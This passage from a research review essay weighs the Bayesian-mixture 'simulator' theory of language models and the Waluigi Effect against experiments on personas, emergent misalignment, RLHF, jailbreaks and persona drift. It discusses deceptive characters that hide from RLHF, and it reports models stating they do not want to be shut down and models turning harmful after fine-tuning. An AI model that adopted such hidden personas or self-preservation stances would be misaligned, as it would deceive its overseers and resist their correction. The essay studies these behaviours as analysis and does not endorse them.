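Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property directly. They gave six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, the results of 50 coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more. If a model averages over coins with fixed biases, the probability it gives heads should stay the same on average as it generates tosses. Over 25 tosses, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models left that range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

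Their result counts against a mixture of fixed coins, but it doesn't refute Nardo's formula. With unlimited memory, the decomposition with one premise for every possible sequence fits any model, and its weights are always martingales. Nobody can test the formula without first specifying which premises are in the mixture, so whether the theory is testable depends on the preferred decomposition problem.

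Other coin experiments have had mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with biased expectations but then update them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The results in *BayesBench* (2026) were less favourable. Models saw 100 tosses one at a time and predicted the next toss after each one. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the predicted chance of heads should be about 75%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went almost to 0% or 100%. Some of the larger models' overconfidence may come from the question, because a chatbot that has learned to give the best answer will say "heads" if heads is more likely.

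In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. It answered each question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities of the answers drifted for about the first five rounds and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared if the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given separately. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

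### Looking for the weights inside the network

Even if two decompositions give identical outputs, the network might track the weights of one and not the other. Researchers can look for this tracking using hidden Markov processes, which are simple machines that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a letter at each move. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities, together called the belief state, after every letter. This is Nardo's formula with hidden states in place of premises.

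Small transformers that learn to predict such letters keep track of the belief state, according to *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). A linear formula can recover the belief state from the network's internal activity, including the fractal that the possible belief states form in one of these processes.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended this to six general-purpose models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study so that the training data was unlikely to contain them. For each sequence, they fitted a linear formula to predict the belief state from the model's activity at 1,000 positions and tested it at 4,000 others. In the best layer, the formula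 explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state. When they shuffled the belief states, it explained almost none.

They also changed the part of the activity that encoded the belief state. The models predicted about as well as before when given the correct belief state and much worse when given an unrelated one, so they use this information. This is the best evidence so far for something like Nardo's weights, and it is also the kind of evidence needed to choose premises objectively.

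But these worlds are tiny, with two or three letters and a few hidden states, and Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. Even there, the largest model was typically only about as accurate as a predictor that looks at about the last four letters. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a variable with eight hidden states influenced ordinary-looking text. A model trained on the text encoded the probabilities of the eight states, but with more noise than an ideal observer would have.

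### Personas

Research on character traits is closer to what Nardo had in mind. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of network activity that control traits such as flattery or making up facts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers find a vector by averaging the activity for responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for responses that don't. They can then add the vector while the model runs to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

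A mixture of a pirate and a lawyer would produce a pirate in some runs and a lawyer in others, whereas adding a pirate vector to a lawyer might produce a lawyer who talks like a pirate. But *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that adding a vector changes P(s), the weight of a persona before any text, while examples in the prompt change its weight through Bayes' rule. If so, a persona should take over suddenly as examples accumulate, as the always-heads coin does in the table, and adding a vector should change how many examples this takes. Models behaved this way in tests on five kinds of persona. These experiments come close to testing Nardo's formula, although the researchers chose the personas.

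In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic apply the same idea to training. In their account, a base model has learned a distribution over personas, and each later training example is evidence about one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They credit Janus and others with the general idea. One of their examples is a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. This example fits Nardo's premises even better than personas do, because the training changed the whole simulated world, not only the speaker.

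A commenter objected that Marks and colleagues could have explained many of their results just as well if the results had been the opposite, and asked for predictions in advance. The commenter admitted that the bird names are harder to dismiss. Models also make mistakes that no human character would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network portraying the Assistant badly. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute. Such mistakes are also a problem for Nardo's epistemic pluralism, since experts on people would not have predicted them.

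The main rival view is that RLHF and later reinforcement learning turn the network itself into a single agent, like AlphaGo. Another commenter argued that the distinction between the network and the Assistant breaks down as developers do more of this training.

One experiment on the persona selection model gives this view some support. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. They cut the user's message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to Claude's preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

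A model that only predicted how a fair coin would land should not do this, especially in the user's part of the conversation. Marks and colleagues discuss several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, those preferences may carry over to other characters, or the model may now predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Only the first explanation would make the network an agent, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

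Some evidence also suggests that later training leaves much of the base model in place. When given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features researchers found in a chatbot were absent from its base model. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this later training, but they think this could happen if the expansion continues.

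## Whether chatbots tend to turn into their opposites

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Nardo published on 3 March 2023, makes two claims. The first is that training a model to have some trait makes it easier to get the opposite trait out of it. The second is that the more a chatbot writes in a conversation, the more likely it is to turn into its opposite, the "waluigi", and that it then stays that way. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a chatbot might be easy to push into bad behaviour but recover soon afterwards.

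### Why a trait might bring its opposite with it

Nardo's example is Bob, a chatbot character whose prompt establishes that he hates croissants. According to Nardo, the model will also give some weight to the possibility that Bob secretly loves them. Nardo offers three explanations for this, and calls them the same explanation expressed in different ways.

One reason a chatbot might turn into its opposite is that rules tend to appear in text near people who break them. If a forum bans talk of pink elephants, its members have probably been discussing them. Similarly, a man who keeps declaring his hatred of croissants sounds like a character in a novel who secretly likes them and lives under a government that bans them. A model trained on many novels will predict text that fits that story.

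Another argument is about the length of descriptions. Specifying what politeness or honesty is takes a lot of information, but specifying whether a character has the trait or its opposite takes perhaps a single bit. Once training has located a polite and honest character, locating a rude and dishonest one therefore takes little more information. Finally, stories pair heroes with villains who have the reverse traits. Someone who has met the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can more or less predict Cruella De Vil.

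These arguments suggest that the opposite character is close by, but not that it is likely to appear. A character can be one bit away in a description and still have a tiny probability, and training on good answers directly targets that bit. One commenter also pointed out that more capable models are better at following all kinds of strange prompts, so they might become easier to mislead for reasons unrelated to waluigis. The same commenter thought ChatGPT's training had made it harder to mislead. Another commenter suggested testing whether a model behaves more like a waluigi after RLHF than before.

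Nardo also used the first claim to explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. On this account, the badly behaved character is already in the mixture, and the prompt gives it more weight rather than persuading a well-behaved character to misbehave.

### Why a conversation might end with the waluigi

According to the argument for the second claim, a waluigi posing as the luigi might say anything the luigi would say, so no good line can rule out the waluigi. But the luigi would never say some of the things a waluigi says after dropping the pretence, so one such line can rule out the luigi. Nardo conjectured that waluigis are attractor states and that a long enough conversation will end in one.

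Nardo's evidence came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot also known as Sydney, which insulted and argued with users in February 2023. In a collection of these conversations, Nardo saw the chatbot turn hostile but never turn friendly again. This is weak evidence because the conversations were chosen for bad behaviour, so one in which Bing was rude once and then apologised was less likely to be included. A commenter reported the opposite pattern in ChatGPT, which gave one harmful answer after a jailbreak and then went back to normal, but the commenter hadn't tested this rigorously.

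Other readers objected to the mathematics, arguing that good behaviour is evidence for the luigi, so the waluigi should become less probable as a conversation goes well. Suppose the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally probable at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, and the chance that a B ever appears never exceeds 50%, however long the text gets.

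Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this holds only for a model with unlimited memory. Old evidence drops out of a real model's context window, so the waluigi's weight stops falling at some small value. With a window of ten letters, for example, it never drops below 1/1025. The next letter then always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, so a B will eventually appear. If the waluigi writes only Bs from then on, the luigi never returns.

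On 13 March Nardo agreed that a finite window favours waluigis, but conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", because the text might get stuck somewhere else first, for instance by repeating one word forever. Nardo also wondered whether "attractor" was the right term for the idea that the luigi's weight grows slowly and can shrink again, whereas the waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token.

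Even that jump is debatable, since fiction also has heroes who pretend to be villains. Nardo accepted that a chatbot that says something villainous might still be playing such a double agent, but guessed that the chance was small. Nardo also argued that this would be of little help to a developer, because a hero posing as a villain will still hand over forbidden information.

### The toy model in Remark 6

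A week after this concession, Remark 6 of *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* modeled the argument as a small Markov chain. Its vocabulary has a friendly token F, an unfriendly token U and a null token for padding. The luigi always writes F. The waluigi writes F with probability 0.9 and U with probability 0.1 until a U appears in the window, then writes only U. The model starts with a weight of 0.9 on the luigi and 0.1 on the waluigi, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule based on the window's contents.

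If the window holds k friendly tokens and nothing else, the chance that the next token is a U is

p = 0.1 × 0.1(0.9^k) / (0.9 + 0.1(0.9^k)).

The fraction is the waluigi's weight after k friendly tokens, and the 0.1 in front of it is the chance that a waluigi defects at the next step. A full page of Fs stays the same until the first U, so the average wait is 1/p tokens:

| Window length k | Waluigi's weight | Chance of U next | Average wait in tokens |
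|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 0.37% | 268 |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.0057% | 17,000 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.00003% | 3.4 million |
| 2,048 | 2 × 10^−95 | 2 × 10^−96 | 5 × 10^95 |

After the first U, the luigi's weight is zero and the page fills with Us. Nardo is therefore right that this chain always ends on a page of Us, but with GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, that would take longer than a human lifetime. If the model had unlimited memory, the chance of ever seeing a U would be 0.1, the waluigi's starting weight.

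In this model, the danger also comes earlier than the essay warned. A conversation that starts with an empty window has a 1% chance of a U at the first token and about a 10% chance within the first 100, with more than half of that risk in the first seven tokens. With a long window, the chance rises very little after that. Nardo writes in Remark 6 that longer windows make absorbing states "stickier", because the model has more evidence for whatever is going on. But in the toy model, a longer window also makes a page of friendly tokens stickier.

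Tomek Korbak, who had objected to strictly absorbing states in general, called the toy model implausible because a real waluigi can always switch back to a luigi. Switching back can have a large effect. If the window holds 100 tokens and the model returns to a friendly page after an average of 1,000 unfriendly tokens, it would be friendly about 99.97% of the time. The long-run behaviour depends on how often the model turns bad and how quickly it recovers, which can only be measured by experiment.

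### Do wrong answers lead to more wrong answers?

Robert Huben, who had commented on the *Remarks* as Robert_AIZI, ran an early experiment on GPT-3.5 in 2023. He gave the model easy questions with two possible answers, such as whether apples are red or blue. Each conversation already contained zero to ten wrong answers, presented as the model's own. He combined these histories with ten different prompts and measured how often the model got the next question wrong.

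Under seven of the prompts, the model made almost no mistakes after up to two wrong answers, but its error rate then rose steadily to about 70% after ten. Two other prompts asked for consistency. One told the model to match its earlier answers, and the other told it to choose between being a "Luigi" who is always right and a "Waluigi" who is always wrong. Under these two prompts, the error rate was above 90% after four wrong answers. The tenth prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, and it nearly always did.

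Huben had first published the opposite result because of a bug. It labelled the earlier wrong answers as system messages, which developers use for instructions, instead of as the model's own replies. The wrong answers then had little effect on the model's later ones, and Huben became very sceptical of the waluigi effect. He changed his mind when he corrected the labels.

The corrected experiment supports only a mild version of the second claim. Earlier bad behaviour does make more of it likely. But in the essay a single line was enough to cause a collapse, while under most prompts it took at least three wrong answers to bring GPT-3.5's error rate to 10%. Even after ten, the model was still right about 30% of the time, which doesn't look like an absorbing set. Huben also wrote the wrong answers himself, so the experiment can't show how often a model would start making them or whether it would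 recover. A model that simply continues patterns, without any waluigi, would also behave this way.

Huben also tested Nardo's idea that extreme flattery backfires. Nardo argued that a character with an IQ of 9000 must be fictional, and that supposedly brilliant characters in bad fiction make stupid mistakes. Huben told the model that it had an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1000, and found no significant difference in how earlier mistakes affected it.

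### Does RLHF remove the waluigi?

Nardo concludes that RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate solution" to the AI alignment problem. A waluigi that hides its nature gives the answers that raters like, so the training does not penalize it. Nardo also cites experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which larger models and models with more RLHF were more likely to make worrying statements, such as saying they did not want to be shut down.

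cfoster0 thought this was the weakest part of the essay. A character that behaves well during training and then starts ranting about toaster ovens would also get good ratings, but nobody worries about it, because it probably never shows up in training and so gains nothing. To make matters worse, RLHF would have to strengthen deceptive characters more than honest ones, and Nardo had not explained how. Nardo replied with a picture of 1,000 characters from which RLHF removes the ones that behave badly. This shows how a well-hidden waluigi could survive. But the honest characters survive as well, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Removing the openly bad characters is an improvement, even if it is an incomplete one.

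Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove a theorem that seems at first to supply the missing explanation. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, they treat a model as a combination of components, one of them a luigi. Nardo averages the components' probabilities, whereas they multiply them, each raised to the power of its weight. They show that if the luigi's weight goes up while the model's overall output stays nearly the same, either components that oppose the luigi must gain influence or components that agree with it must lose some. In the simplest case, where a waluigi is the luigi's exact mirror image, raising the luigi's weight by 0.1 without changing the output requires raising the waluigi's by 0.1 too.

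This result concerns the first claim, but it depends heavily on the condition that the output doesn't change. If one component pushes harder and the output stays the same, something else must be pushing back. But developers use RLHF to change the output, and if it changes enough, the theorem no longer implies that there is a waluigi. Lee and colleagues also note that their components need not correspond to personas inside a real network. They prove, again as an approximation for small changes, that bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the luigi alone.

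Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suggested a different remedy in a comment on the essay. In early 2023 the internet contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so models drew on fiction to portray one. Kulveit expected most of the problem to disappear if developers trained models on many conversations in which the assistant never turns bad, or makes a small slip and corrects itself. The models would then learn that assistants are a separate kind of character that doesn't follow the rules of drama.

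### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots by giving them a small amount of further training on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a computer security course, most of the effect disappeared. The models therefore seem to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

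Nardo's argument about description lengths fits this result well. If the model already represents a good assistant as a set of traits, a narrow push might reverse many of them together. Alternatively, broad misalignment may be a by-product of training, because some changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours the persona explanation. It reports that four unrelated kinds of bad data draw on a shared persona pattern that exists in the network before fine-tuning. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made the models worse overall instead of diluting the effect.

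The pattern seems to come from villains in ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had strengthened features of the network related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. By artificially strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

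These studies support part of the first claim, that a model can play a bad character and that a narrow intervention can bring it out. But they don't show that training the model to be good made that character easier to bring out, since the model could have learned about villains from the web anyway. The sarcasm and domination also suggest a stock villain more than an assistant with every trait reversed.

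The bad character isn't always consistent, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved just as badly but described themselves as aligned. Neither outcome gives the waluigi theory much support, because a waluigi might lie about itself and so the theory fits both. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to portray different characters, as well as shifting weight towards dark ones.

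One result gives Nardo some support on RLHF. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions in 2025. Standard alignment training made the model behave safely in chat-like situations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on tasks. The training may simply not have carried over to a different kind of task, which would explain the result without a character who is hiding.

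### Training on stories about good AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out something close to Kulveit's proposal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For some models they removed most of it. For others they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other:

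| Training text | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the difference survived later chatbot training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with the good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training, as Lee and colleagues' theorem about bringing out the waluigi first would suggest. But Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding bad examples that did lasting harm.

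This result supports Kulveit's idea and counts against a strong version of the first claim. The added documents explained why the AI had avoided the bad action, so they repeatedly mentioned the temptation. If rules mainly taught models to expect people to break them, the bad choices should have become more common. However, the questions measured what the models chose by default, not how easily a user could get them to do the opposite. Each question was also a single exchange, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in long conversations.

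*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to measuring how easily a user could bring out the opposite. The researchers inserted short moral reflections by an assistant character, based on a written set of principles, into ordinary training documents. Later training tied the chatbot to this character. They tested models with 1.7 billion parameters using jailbreaks from five test collections. Attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against a model that had reflections in 10% of its documents from the start of training, 63% less often than against a model trained without them. Contrary to the first claim, more training for good behaviour made bad behaviour harder to elicit, at least in these very small models.

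### What happens in long conversations

Chatbots change as conversations get longer, but usually not into their opposites. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of models instructed to play a role. In one, the models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. In another, they gradually stopped following users' requests and went back to their default behaviour. Max H, a commenter on the *Remarks*, saw this in 2023, when GPT-4 was playing a fictional character and soon slipped back into the voice of a generic assistant. This kind of drift leads a chatbot playing a villain back to the luigi.

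The default character can drift too. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They measured how closely the network's activity matched its usual activity as an assistant. The activity stayed close to usual in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when the user had emotional problems or wanted to discuss whether AI is self-aware. However, a model can become less like an assistant without becoming malicious. Claude's conversations with itself, for example, drifted towards spiritual bliss rather than hostility.

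The drift also doesn't seem to be permanent. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off over many turns instead of growing without limit, and that reminders could reduce it. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long programming sessions, one of which had 9,643 steps. Many drifted in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the old text with a summary didn't reliably help, but a single reminder of the assistant role largely restored it. One reminder should not have been enough to do this if the models had been in an absorbing set.

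These studies all measured drift in general. Testing the second claim requires a model that has already misbehaved. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens next. They had 48 students try to jailbreak Minerva, a small Italian model, and used an automatic safety checker to label each reply in 597 conversations. The checker found unsafe replies in 202 conversations. In 87 of those, the model later gave a safe reply, usually after one or two unsafe ones. It then stayed safe for an average of three to four turns, often while the student kept attacking.

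So a bad reply doesn't permanently remove the luigi, at least in this model. But the figures probably make recovery look faster than it is, because the averages include only conversations in which the model recovered. It never recovered in the other 115, though students often moved on as soon as an attack had worked, before the model had a chance to recover. The checker was also unreliable, and its verdicts differed from those of human judges in 23% of the conversations.
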